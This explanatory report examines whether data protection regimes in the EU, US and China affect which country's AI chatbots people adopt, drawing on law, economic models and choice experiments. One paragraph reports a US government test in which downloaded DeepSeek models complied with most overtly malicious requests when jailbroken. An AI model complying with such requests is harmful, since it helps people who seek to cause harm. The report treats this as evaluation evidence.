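# Do data protection rules shape which country's AI people use?

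## What a data law covers, and how it could reach a user's choice

Data protection law governs who may collect, store, move and read information about people. These rules differ widely between countries, which matters to ordinary people now that they type medical worries and family quarrels into AI chatbots run by foreign firms. Governments and technology companies often argue that strict rules help a country export its AI, because people abroad will choose it if they trust the law behind it. This is true only if the law protects foreign users in a way that rival services do not match, and if that protection changes which AI they choose or others choose for them.

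A jurisdiction's data governance regime consists of the laws and state powers that settle these matters. A regime can produce privacy guarantees, which are promises about data handling that a law or regulator can enforce. A company's statement that it respects privacy is a guarantee only if some authority can hold the company to it.

Suppose a retired teacher in Lisbon wants a chatbot to help her understand a diagnosis. She could use ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, or install the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. She could also use a chat service that a European hosting company runs on a DeepSeek model. This is possible because DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, which means anyone may download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers.

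Calling these an American, a Chinese and a European option mixes up the developer's home country, where her messages end up, and the law that binds the operator, the firm that runs the service. The DeepSeek app sends her messages straight to China, and the law professor Théodore Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the company's privacy policy says so. Yet the operator also owes her duties under European law, since it offers its service in Portugal. With the European host, the developer is still Chinese, but her messages stay on the host's machines and never reach DeepSeek. With ChatGPT, the server's location matters less than she might think, because American disclosure law applies to the company that controls the data, wherever the data is stored.

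Moving a model to a European server changes who can read a user's messages but does not change the model itself. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek weights. As Christakis recounts, the models complied with 94 to 100 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used well-known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), compared with 5 to 12 percent for American reference models. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. An American agency is not a disinterested judge of a Chinese rival, but moving a model would not change its behaviour even if these figures were wrong. A data law regulates the operator and its handling of data, so a user who wants a safe or uncensored model cannot rely on the law to provide one.

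### Three regimes

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. It puts duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and on the processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), requires a firm to have one of six lawful grounds, such as consent, for processing personal data. The firm must collect only what its stated purpose requires, secure the data, and keep it no longer than necessary. An independent authority in each member state supervises compliance.

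Under Chapter V of the regulation, Article 44 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) permits a transfer of personal data to a country outside the Union only if it meets the chapter's conditions. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that the other country protects personal data well enough. The Commission proposes the decision, and the member states approve it after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Data can then flow to the country as if it were inside the Union, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page. Article 45, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 45 GDPR Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*, requires the Commission to weigh the rule of law, human rights and national security legislation as well as the country's privacy statute. China has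 no adequacy decision. Brazil gained one in January 2026 and joined 16 others, according to Joe Duball in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*.

The American decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers only companies that sign up to it. More than 3,700 had done so by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Courts struck down the two earlier arrangements that the framework replaced, and the EU's highest court has yet to rule on a challenge to this one by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. If he wins, exporters can still use standard contract clauses.

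The transfer rules probably do not apply when the teacher uses DeepSeek. Christakis points to EDPB guidance under which Chapter V does not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from a person in the Union, and he criticises the Berlin data protection commissioner for describing DeepSeek's practice as a transfer. DeepSeek must still have a lawful ground for processing her data, tell her how it uses the data, give her access to it and keep it secure. A Lisbon clinic that pasted patients' records into the same app would be exporting them itself, so the transfer rules would apply. Adequacy decisions therefore mainly affect what organisations buy, and a study of individual app users is unlikely to detect their effect.

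The United States has no single counterpart to the GDPR. Congress has passed separate laws for particular sectors, such as health records and children's data, and a number of states have added general privacy laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that break public promises about data, which makes the pledges American firms give Europeans under the Data Privacy Framework enforceable. The Supreme Court has since upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause, and in response the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework. Duball reported that officials on both sides told a conference in November 2026 they saw no threat to the framework.

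Government access is a separate part of American data law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 added a section to federal law titled *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (GovInfo). It requires American providers to disclose data under the stored-communications statute if the data is in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the country. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further for people like the teacher, because agencies use it to target non-Americans they believe are abroad. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026, according to CBS News's *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues because a court approved a one-year certification in March, and providers must still hand over data while it runs, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section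 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some in Congress want to add a warrant requirement, which would protect Americans whose messages the agencies search but not the teacher.

China has three main statutes. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, governs networks inside the country, and its third article puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party (CSET translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and extended liability to any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity (Laney Zhang, Library of Congress, *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, 2026). Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security organs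 need data and have completed "strict approval formalities" (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

The third statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, resembles European law. In the translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, it requires consent or another listed ground, limits collection to the smallest scope the purpose needs, and lets people consult and copy their data. The law firm Linklaters, in *Data Protected PRC*, reads it as covering all processing inside China, which would protect the teacher's messages once they reach DeepSeek's servers. It differs from the European model in its exceptions for the state. State bodies need not notify a person if notice would impede their duties. The EDPB commissioned a study that covers China, *Legal study on government access to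 data in third countries*. According to the law firm Schjødt's summary in *Is it safe to transfer personal data to China, India, or Russia?*, the study found that China's constitution does not restrict the authorities' access in any way and that they may set data protection rules aside for national security or general order. Comparing privacy statutes alone would place China close to Europe, which is the reason for counting state powers as part of a regime.

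### Whom the GDPR binds

Article 3 of the GDPR determines whether European law can serve as a selling point. Its first paragraph applies the regulation to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. The user's location does not matter, so a hosting company in Amsterdam owes the same duties to users in Nairobi and Lisbon. The second paragraph covers firms with no European establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the Union, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on territorial scope* (2019), the test applies to each processing activity, not to the company as a whole. The same firm can therefore fall under the GDPR for its Portuguese users but not for its Kenyan ones.

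| Option | GDPR for a user in Lisbon | GDPR for a user in Nairobi | Foreign state powers over the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Applies | Generally does not apply | American |
| DeepSeek app | Applies, though regulators have struggled to enforce it | Generally does not apply | Chinese |
| DeepSeek model at a European host | Applies | Applies | None from the model; American if the host rents from a US cloud company |

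Inside the EU, then, the GDPR sets the same minimum rules for every competitor, so a European firm cannot offer the teacher GDPR rights that ChatGPT's users lack. At most, it can offer freedom from American or Chinese disclosure orders and rights that are easier to enforce, because its offices and assets are within a regulator's reach. Comparing European and foreign services inside the EU cannot show how much users value the GDPR, since the law applies to both.

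Outside Europe, the guarantee could set European firms apart, because European rules still bind them there but don't bind their rivals. The gap may be small, though. Many countries have their own data protection laws, and users in Brazil, whose law the European Commission has judged equivalent, already have broadly similar rights. Global firms also sometimes apply European rules to all their customers because one set of procedures is easier to run. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, and it shrinks European firms' advantage as more of their rivals do it.

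### Four channels from a regime to adoption

Adoption here means actual use. A data protection regime could affect it through users' preference for protection, home bias, availability, or organisations' compliance duties. Each would produce a different pattern in the data.

Advocates of strict rules usually expect them to work through users' preference for protection. For this to happen, users must know of the guarantee, believe it, and value it enough to accept lower quality, a higher price or a change of habit. If they do, they should favour the protected service even when it is foreign, and more strongly for a medical question than for a recipe. Use should also rise when a law is tightened and the product stays the same. In a choice experiment, where researchers randomly vary product features and ask people to choose, the guarantee should affect choices even after accounting for country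 of origin.

Home bias is a preference for services or storage in one's own country, whatever its rules. It can be recognised by its symmetry, with Portuguese users leaning towards European services, Chinese users towards Chinese ones, and people in countries with weak privacy law towards their own. A new data law should barely change it. Home bias can easily be mistaken for trust in regulation, because a European who prefers a European chatbot for patriotic reasons will often mention privacy when a pollster asks why. It also doesn't help European services attract users abroad, since someone in Nairobi has no patriotic reason to choose them.

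Bans, company withdrawals, prices and the apps that come with a phone limit which AI products people can choose, and their effects tend to appear as sudden changes in use at a border or on a particular date. *When data security drives AI preference*, from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes how OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China and cut off the remaining access in 2024, and how Anthropic never made its Claude models available there. The low use of both in China is therefore not evidence of what Chinese users want. Strict data rules can work against the country that has them if firms delay a product or keep it off the market there to avoid compliance costs.

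Organisations face compliance duties that individuals do not. A hospital or bank may have to refuse a service that its staff use at home, so a law can change what organisations buy even if nobody involved cares about privacy. Evidence of this effect would include a gap between corporate and private use, larger effects in regulated industries, and different choices for different tasks within the same firm. Chinese law imposes one such compliance duty in Article 40 of the Personal Information Protection Law. In Creemers and Webster's translation, it requires critical infrastructure operators and firms that handle large volumes of personal data to store that data inside China, which is known as data localisation.

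The channels are hard to separate in practice. In a study summarised by CUHK Business School, Jiang Wenxi, Gao Zhenyu and colleagues examined more than 28,000 exchanges between Chinese listed companies and their investors from January 2022 to June 2025. Many firms held back from AI while the leading models were foreign, then adopted it faster once DeepSeek arrived. The firms most reluctant to use foreign models were often those whose annual reports emphasised data, and firms that did use them kept them to low-risk work such as translation. This looks like compliance, though home bias or political caution among investors would fit the share price results equally well. Share prices rose for firms that announced AI adoption, particularly in strategic sectors, but firms that said they used foreign AI saw no such gain. Foreign models were also hard to get throughout the period, so availability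 explains some of the pattern.

### Measuring adoption

A national AI ecosystem consists of the models, apps, cloud hosts and devices that one country's firms supply. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, divide the wider supply chain into ten layers, from minerals and energy through chips, networks, data centres, software standards, data and models to applications, with talent and governance cutting across them. They rate China a leader in every layer, the United States in all but physical inputs, and the EU in all but computing hardware. The teacher who picks the European host uses a Chinese model on a European service that may well run on American-designed chips. Which country's AI she has adopted therefore depends on which layer is counted. A privacy guarantee mainly covers the application and the host, because those layers handle her data.

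The best measures of adoption are active users, market share and purchases, but each has limits. Market share depends on what the analyst includes in the market, and a count of visits to a chatbot's website misses people who use the same model inside another company's product. Purchases show what an employer paid for, but staff may not use it. Downloads are weaker evidence, because someone who tries an app once and deletes it counts the same as a daily user. Stated intentions are weaker still. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who runs it. According to a figure Christakis cites, 63 percent of new fine-tuned (further trained) models on the sharing platform Hugging Face start from a Chinese base model. This is a fair sign of what developers build with, but a poor guide to whose servers their users rely on, and so whose law applies.

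Even with perfect measures, a correlation between the strictness of a country's rules and its firms' market share would be weak evidence that the rules shape which AI people use. China has a detailed privacy statute, and DeepSeek holds 89 percent of the market there, according to Christakis, but the absence of the leading American services could explain that share. Worldwide, the correlation is probably negative, since the United States and China dominate AI and the EU has the most celebrated privacy law. That is also weak evidence, because American and Chinese firms have more capital, more computing power and large home markets. Market share could also affect the rules, if governments regulate most readily where the firms affected are foreign. And there are only a handful of major regimes to compare, so almost any other difference between them could explain the pattern. Better evidence comes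 from natural experiments, in which a law or a ban changes conditions for some people and not for others, and from choice experiments that vary the data protection guarantee and the AI's country of origin separately.

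## What economic theory predicts about privacy rules and demand

Someone choosing a chatbot can compare answers, price and speed, but cannot see what happens to their messages afterwards, so a careful firm and a careless one look the same. The economic case for privacy rules starts from this problem.

### How a rule could raise demand

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. His example is used cars, whose quality varies evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times as much, so both could gain from every sale. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer,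 who will not pay 1 for it. A lower price does not help, because owners then withdraw the best remaining cars, so no trade takes place at any price.

Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar (2003) applied this model to websites in *Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies*. Users who cannot recognise a site that respects their privacy will not pay more for it, so the site gives up income from data and gets nothing in return. The web has not collapsed as Akerlof's car market does, since most sites are free and useful, but the model still predicts that careful firms will leave the market or become careless.

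Virtually every privacy policy opens by calling users' privacy a top priority, and many go on to admit that other companies may track visitors, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). A site that allows no tracking therefore has trouble standing out. A couple of search engines advertise that they collect no user data, but website publishers rarely compete on privacy, according to *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025). Cecere, Le Guel and Omrani (2018) argue in *Why Does No One Read Website Privacy Policies* that firms have no incentive to declare what they really do with data, because almost nobody, including regulators, reads the policies.

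Akerlof listed institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A privacy guarantee can do the same if a firm has to pay when it mishandles data. The promise is then more expensive for a firm that intends to break it, which gives users a reason to believe it. More users should therefore choose a firm that offers the guarantee.

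Chen, Hua and Maskus (2020), in *International Protection of Consumer Data*, give this argument a formal version. In their model a firm sells a product and earns extra revenue by using its customers' data. The amount of use, *x*, runs from 0 to 1, and customers dislike it. They can see one part of it before they buy (*x₁*) but not the other (*x₂*), so that

*x* = *θx₁* + (1 − *θ*)*x₂*

where *θ* is the weight of the visible part. The firm always sets the hidden part to its maximum of 1, because hidden use earns money without putting anyone off. Customers expect this and buy less. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the firm would earn most by holding *x* at 0.3, but that only 40 percent of its data use is visible. Even if it cuts the visible part to zero, *x* cannot fall below 0.6. If a law makes 70 percent visible, the firm can reach 0.3. It then charges a higher price, sells more and earns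 a larger profit.

A firm can therefore gain from a law that restricts it, because the law lets it make a promise that customers would otherwise doubt. However, the model has no rival firm, and its customers correctly guess how the firm uses data even though they cannot see it. The model explains how a credible rule could raise a firm's sales, but not whether the firm would win customers from a competitor.

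### Enforcement and attention

A rule makes a promise credible only if someone enforces it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model a game between users, AI developers and regulators, in which each group gradually copies whichever of its members do best. A developer does better by following the rules only if

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

where *u* is the punishment for unsafe products, *x* is now the share of users who adopt the AI, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and *c* is the extra cost of complying. With a punishment of 10, and with half of users adopting and half of regulators enforcing, compliance pays only if it costs less than 2.5.

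In the basic version of the game, regulators always do better by cutting corners, because enforcement is expensive and users cannot tell a diligent regulator from a lax one. Heavier punishments do not change this. Trust can develop if governments reward regulators for catching offenders and the AI is not too risky to use, or if users can see the regulators' records and enforcement is not too costly. The second route is hard for a country hoping to export its AI, because a user in Nairobi would need some idea of how well a regulator in Dublin or Paris does its job.

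Users may also have to keep checking AI developers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a developer less often. In its model, AI becomes both safe and widely used only when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally. The second condition is hard to meet for data handling. The teacher in Lisbon can compare a chatbot's medical answer with a leaflet from her clinic, but she has no easy way to find out who read her question.

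Users must also know about the rule, and even that may not be enough. *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing* (Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people facing constant consent requests stop considering them carefully. Many also lack settled privacy preferences, so they tend to act on what they want at that moment, such as reading an article behind a consent box. The teacher wants to understand her diagnosis tonight, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and distant, and she may never be able to trace it to the chatbot.

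Better information also may not draw in new users. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people made decisions alone or handed them to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them bad. Accuracy labels helped participants pick better systems but did not increase how often they used AI. Even participants who saw full information handed over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. The labels described accuracy, not privacy, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that a credible signal may move people between services more readily than it persuades non-users to start.

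### Data about other people

Even users who know and care about privacy rules may have little reason to pay for protection, because other people's data can reveal information about them. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) models consumers whose preferences are correlated, so what a platform learns about some of them helps it predict the rest. Giving each person control over their own data, as the GDPR does, is therefore not enough for information to be used efficiently.

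If a teacher uses a chatbot with privacy protections but her sister describes the family's history of heart disease to an unprotected one, the teacher's choice keeps less of her information secret. This makes her own protection less valuable to her and increases the value of a law that covers both sisters. People could therefore sensibly vote for strict privacy law and still use an unprotected service, so survey support for a law does not predict demand for the products it covers.

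### What the rules cost

Privacy rules can also affect how much a firm improves its product. Lefouili, Madio and Toh (2023), in *Privacy Regulation and Quality-Enhancing Innovation*, study a monopolist that offers a free service and earns money by disclosing users' data to others. A legal cap on disclosure reduces what the firm earns from each user, so it has less reason to improve the service. But the cap also makes the service more attractive to people who care about privacy, so the firm gains more from improvements that would bring them in.

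Which effect is larger depends on the share of users who care about privacy. A cap raises investment in quality if that share is above a threshold and lowers it if the share is below. The threshold is one minus the ratio of the weakest to the strongest privacy concern among those users. For example, if the most concerned mind disclosure twice as much as the least concerned, the threshold is one half. Users can still benefit from the cap when the share is somewhat below the threshold, because the privacy they gain outweighs the lost quality. The result also holds when the model includes network effects, where a service becomes more useful to each person as others use it.

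Two assumptions favour the rule. Users see the firm's disclosure level before they join, which removes the lemons problem, and the firm has no rival. In a competitive market, users who do not care about privacy could move to an unregulated competitor if quality fell.

Privacy rules may also reduce the number of services available. In the model from *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024), banning platforms from sharing data with buyers can drive out platforms with high costs, and users can lose more from the missing services than they gain in privacy. Dubé and colleagues warn that compliance costs burden small firms most, which can be tested against evidence from the GDPR. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, the economist Michael Metzger found that a minimum quality standard may or may not benefit society even where buyers cannot judge quality. The lemons problem therefore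 does not settle whether a privacy rule is worth these drawbacks.

Privacy rules may affect demand differently abroad than at home. Chen and colleagues extend their model to a firm that sells in two countries under a single data policy, as many global firms do. More visible data use at first raises sales in both countries. Past a certain point, sales fall in the country where people care less about privacy, because the firm raises its price to make up for lost data revenue and customers there do not value the extra protection enough to pay more. A government that caps data use to suit its own citizens ignores this loss. A country's firms could thus lose customers under a strict law in the foreign markets it was supposed to help them win.

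### A protected product against a stronger rival

A small calculation shows how a real preference for protection can coexist with a losing product. It uses the logit model, a standard way of turning the appeal of competing products into market shares. Each person picks whichever of two products, A or B, gives them more utility, meaning overall value to that person. The utility of A is *V*<sub>A</sub> + *ε*<sub>A</sub>. *V*<sub>A</sub> is the part that everyone shares, such as quality, price and data protection, and *ε*<sub>A</sub> is personal taste, which the researcher cannot observe. B's utility has the same form. If tastes are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the share of people who choose A is

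*P*<sub>A</sub> = *e*<sup>*V*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*V*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*V*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

where *e* is about 2.718. Only the difference between *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> matters. If they are equal, the market splits 50:50. Suppose that a privacy guarantee on A alone would move an even split to 60:40. The guarantee must then add ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to *V*<sub>A</sub>, because a 60:40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1. All of these numbers are illustrative, not measured.

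| B's advantage in quality or network | A's share without the guarantee | A's share with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 36% |
| 3.0 | 5% | 7% |

When B's advantage is 1.0, the guarantee raises A's market share by about nine percentage points, but B's share is still almost twice as large. The guarantee can put A in the lead only if B's advantage is below 0.41. It multiplies the odds of choosing A by 1.5 in every row, but the gain in market share shrinks from ten points to two as B's advantage grows. A small change in market share after a new law is therefore weak evidence that users do not care about privacy. They may care as much as they would in an evenly matched market, but face a rival too far ahead for the guarantee to change many choices.

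The gain shrinks further if few people know about the guarantee. If one user in five does, and B's advantage is 1.0, A's share rises from 27 to about 29 percent. If the same law also binds B, as the GDPR does inside the EU, and users value the guarantee equally in both products, the gains cancel and A's share stays at 27 percent. Both products could still attract people who had used neither.

Network effects change this result, because B's advantage depends partly on how many people use it. Suppose half of the 1.0 comes from B's larger user base and shrinks in proportion as the gap in shares closes. Each person who moves to A then makes it slightly more attractive to the next, and A's share settles at about 45 percent instead of 36, provided everyone is free to reconsider. In practice many people are not, because leaving a messaging app does little good unless their contacts leave too, and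 few want to go first. Switching costs, such as lost chat histories and the effort of learning a new product, also keep people from moving even when they would have chosen differently at the start.

A chatbot is useful even if none of the user's friends use it, so its direct network effects should be weaker than a messaging app's. Its switching costs may grow as it stores more about its user. Privacy rules should therefore influence people choosing their first AI service more than people who have used one for years.

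### Predictions to test

| View | Prediction for choice experiments | Prediction for actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Credible rules raise demand | An enforceable guarantee moves choices more than a company's own promise, wherever the firm comes from | Services that a new law binds gain on rivals it does not bind, mainly among people who know the law |
| Users do not notice rules | The guarantee matters once the researcher puts it on the screen | Use barely changes when a law takes effect, unless labels or news coverage draw attention to it |
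| Convenience outweighs diffuse harm | The protected option loses much of its appeal when it is slower or costs more | People who say they are worried keep using the service |
| Other people's data weakens the incentive | People will pay little for protection that covers only themselves | Support for strict law runs well ahead of purchases of protected products |
| Network effects and switching costs hold users | Guarantees have less effect when the rival has the respondent's contacts or history | Scandals bring rivals new sign-ups, but few people abandon the old service |
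| Compliance costs reduce quality or supply | No prediction, because the researcher sets the quality of each option | Products arrive late, get worse or disappear where rules are strict, especially those of small firms |

A positive result in a choice experiment is compatible with every row of the table, because the researcher tells people about the guarantee, sets the quality of each product and usually leaves out the influence of friends and habits. Such an experiment can estimate the equivalent of the 0.41 in the example. Only data on actual use can show how much of it remains when people have not heard of the rule, the rival is better, or all their contacts use another product.

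## Choice experiments: what people pick when the rules are varied

Users normally form a single impression of where a service comes from, which combines the country's privacy law with its reputation. Choice experiments can separate the effects of the two. Two large experiments varied where people's data goes, and at first their results seem to conflict.

### An email assistant with servers in three places

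Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 890 Americans and 844 Europeans in April 2024 whether they would use Smart-Scan, an imaginary AI app that reads a person's email and helps them write better messages. Each participant saw one of twelve versions. In some, the app was already switched on, and in others the user had to activate it. Some gave more detail about the privacy risk, including the risk to people who exchange emails with the user. The researchers also varied the law protecting the data by placing the servers in the European Union, the United States or Hong Kong.

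Storing the data in the EU instead of Hong Kong raised willingness to use the app by 11 percentage points, and storing it in the US raised it by 7. Part of this was home bias, a general preference for servers in one's own jurisdiction, which raised willingness by about 6 points. When the researchers accounted for this preference, the EU effect fell to 8 points and the US effect to 4, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Adding these estimates together roughly shows how much each group preferred each location to Hong Kong.

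| Participants | Servers in the US | Servers in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | +10 points | +8 points |
| Continental Europeans | +4 points | +14 points |

For Americans, European servers did no better than American ones. On these figures, a user from a third country, with no home server to prefer, would favour Europe over America by about 4 points. Each location effect has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap between Europe and America should have roughly the same, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 10 points. The experiment provides good evidence that people prefer European storage to storage in Hong Kong, but only weak evidence that they prefer it to storage in the United States, where many of a European AI firm's competitors are based.

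The table is based on the assumption that home bias is equally strong among Americans and Europeans, which is probably wrong. When Brandimarte and colleagues dropped the assumption, they found a significant home bias only among Americans. This helps the case for exporting European rules. If patriotism explained the European result, Europeans should have preferred EU servers to Hong Kong ones more strongly than Americans did. There was no clear sign of that, and European storage appealed to Americans too.

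Home bias also appears under very different laws. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, some Chinese interviewees felt safer with Chinese AI tools because they believed the data would stay in China. An office worker in Shanghai reasoned that, as a Chinese citizen, she could seek protection in China if something went wrong. Her reasoning is sensible, since courts and regulators are easier to reach at home, but it does not depend on how strict the home country's rules are.

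Server location was a poor guide to which individuals said yes. Brandimarte and colleagues report that a model containing only the experimental features and a marker for the American sample accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation in answers (R² = 0.016). Adding age, gender and attitudes to privacy, risk and AI raised R² to 0.30. A low R² can still accompany a difference that matters to a firm. If 45 percent of one group say yes and 56 percent of another, group membership accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in individual answers, but the second group still provides 11 more customers per hundred people. General wariness predicts an individual's answer much better. Each additional unit on the scale for wanting strong data protection went with a 9-point drop in willingness, although this is only a correlation because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

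Neither the default setting nor the extra risk information had a detectable effect. The result for defaults is weak evidence about real phones, where an app that comes switched on keeps users because turning it off takes effort. On a questionnaire, answering "no" takes no more effort than answering "yes". The result for risk information is also uncertain. The estimate was a 3-point fall in willingness, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, and the information did reduce willingness when the researchers applied stricter rules about whose answers to include.

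### Seven countries and one term in the contract

Prince and Wallsten (2023), in *Do People Around the World Care Where Their Data Are Stored?*, tested for home bias on a larger scale. They commissioned 11,375 completed surveys, 325 on each of five services in each of seven countries. The services were a bank, a healthcare app, a smart home device, a smartphone and social media. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, India, Japan and South Korea.

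Each respondent made ten choices among four privacy packages for the same service. Each package set a sharing rule for several kinds of data. The company might share the data with nobody, only with third parties in the respondent's country, with third parties anywhere, or with third parties anywhere except China and Russia. Each package also included a monthly payment to the respondent, up to $4.25 in the American version.

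Prince and Wallsten summarised the weight of location as a data localisation premium. If someone needs $2.00 a month to accept sharing within the country and $2.50 to accept sharing worldwide, the premium is 25 percent. In general,

*premium* = *β*<sub>worldwide</sub> / *β*<sub>domestic</sub> − 1

where each *β* is the estimated effect of that kind of sharing on a package's appeal, compared with no sharing at all.

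The premium was distinguishable from zero in only 22 of the 175 combinations of service, data type and country. Eight of the 22 were in the United Kingdom, five in Italy, three each in France and the United States, two in Japan, one in South Korea and none in India. Most involved bank balances, facial images, home addresses or phone numbers, which respondents generally disliked sharing with anyone. Some of the 22 are probably due to chance. If every true premium were zero, about 9 combinations would still test as significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and 17 or 18 at a 10 percent threshold.

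The measure also makes real premiums hard to detect, because its denominator is the dislike of domestic sharing. Where that dislike is slight, as it may well be for music preferences, a small error in estimating it changes the ratio a lot. With 325 respondents to a survey, the study could easily miss a moderate premium. It is therefore better evidence against a strong and general demand for localisation than against a modest one.

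Surprisingly, excluding China and Russia from worldwide sharing did not consistently lower the payment people required, as it should have if they feared those governments. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, India and France, 17 of 125 comparisons showed a difference at the 10 percent threshold, where 12 or 13 would be expected by chance, and the differences did not all point the same way. In Japan and South Korea, 17 of 50 comparisons showed a difference, where 5 would be expected by chance. Nearly all of those 17 showed that respondents preferred to include China and Russia.

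Prince and Wallsten suggest that people in Japan and South Korea may worry about the cost of restricting a major trading partner. The wording could also explain the result. The phrase "except China and Russia" may have reminded respondents of a danger that the word "international" did not, and this effect may have been strongest in Japan and South Korea because they neighbour both countries. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

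### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies asked different questions. Prince and Wallsten measured whether people prefer their own country to the whole world. Brandimarte and colleagues also measured whether people prefer one foreign jurisdiction to another. An Indian customer may not care whether her bank shares data only within India or worldwide, yet still prefer European servers to ones in Hong Kong. The two studies' findings on home bias are fairly close. One found it worth 4 to 6 points and clear only among Americans, and the other found it in a minority of cases.

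The two designs also presented location differently. Smart-Scan had one location for the whole service, and it was one of only three things that varied. A respondent choosing a bank package compared four packages, each with five sharing rules and a payment, and the country was a qualification inside some of those 24 entries. The entries described sharing with third parties, although the title of Prince and Wallsten's paper refers to storage. Someone who objects to her bank sharing her balance at all may not be much reassured to learn that the recipient is a local company.

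Real users see both kinds of information. A news story that calls an app Chinese works like the Smart-Scan description, because it attaches a country to the whole product. A privacy policy's clause on international transfers is more like one line in a bank package. A regime may therefore affect choices through headlines even if nobody weighs the specific protections it provides.

The 11 points in the Smart-Scan result could reflect trust in a law or the image of a place. "Servers in the EU" brings to mind the GDPR, but also wealth, familiarity and democratic government, while "servers in Hong Kong" may suggest the Chinese state. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that the GDPR eases people's concerns about apps that collect a lot of data. But their results did not change in a version that varied how prominently the description mentioned each jurisdiction's protection. If the law were driving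 people's answers, a more prominent mention might have changed them, unless people already had the law in mind.

Participants who judged which laws apply by server location would also have been partly mistaken, because neither the GDPR nor American disclosure law depends mainly on where the servers are. The experiment measures how much a claim about server location appeals to people, and some firms could make that claim without offering much of the protection that users infer from it.

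An experimenter could separate the effect of law from that of a country's image by describing the same European server under strict and loose rules, or by giving identical rules to a European and a Brazilian service. Neither team did this. Some survey evidence suggests that people distinguish who made an AI model from who holds their data. The consultancy Artificial Analysis surveyed more than 1,000 users worldwide. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that 71 percent of American and 87 percent of EU respondents were willing to adopt Chinese models, but that more than half in both places would use only models hosted outside Chinese infrastructure. That group seems to object to who can access their data more than to Chinese products as such, though these are only stated intentions.

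### Experiments with AI services

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a recipient's location affects how people judge the sharing of chatbot data. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone received the user's ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random, including the type of recipient, the purpose, and whether the recipient was based in the United States, the EU or China. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

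Average concern was high, at 67. It was less than one point higher when the recipient was Chinese rather than American, and no different when the recipient was European. The type of recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect either. Only procedural safeguards (asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing identifying details) mattered, and they changed the ratings by no more than about four points.

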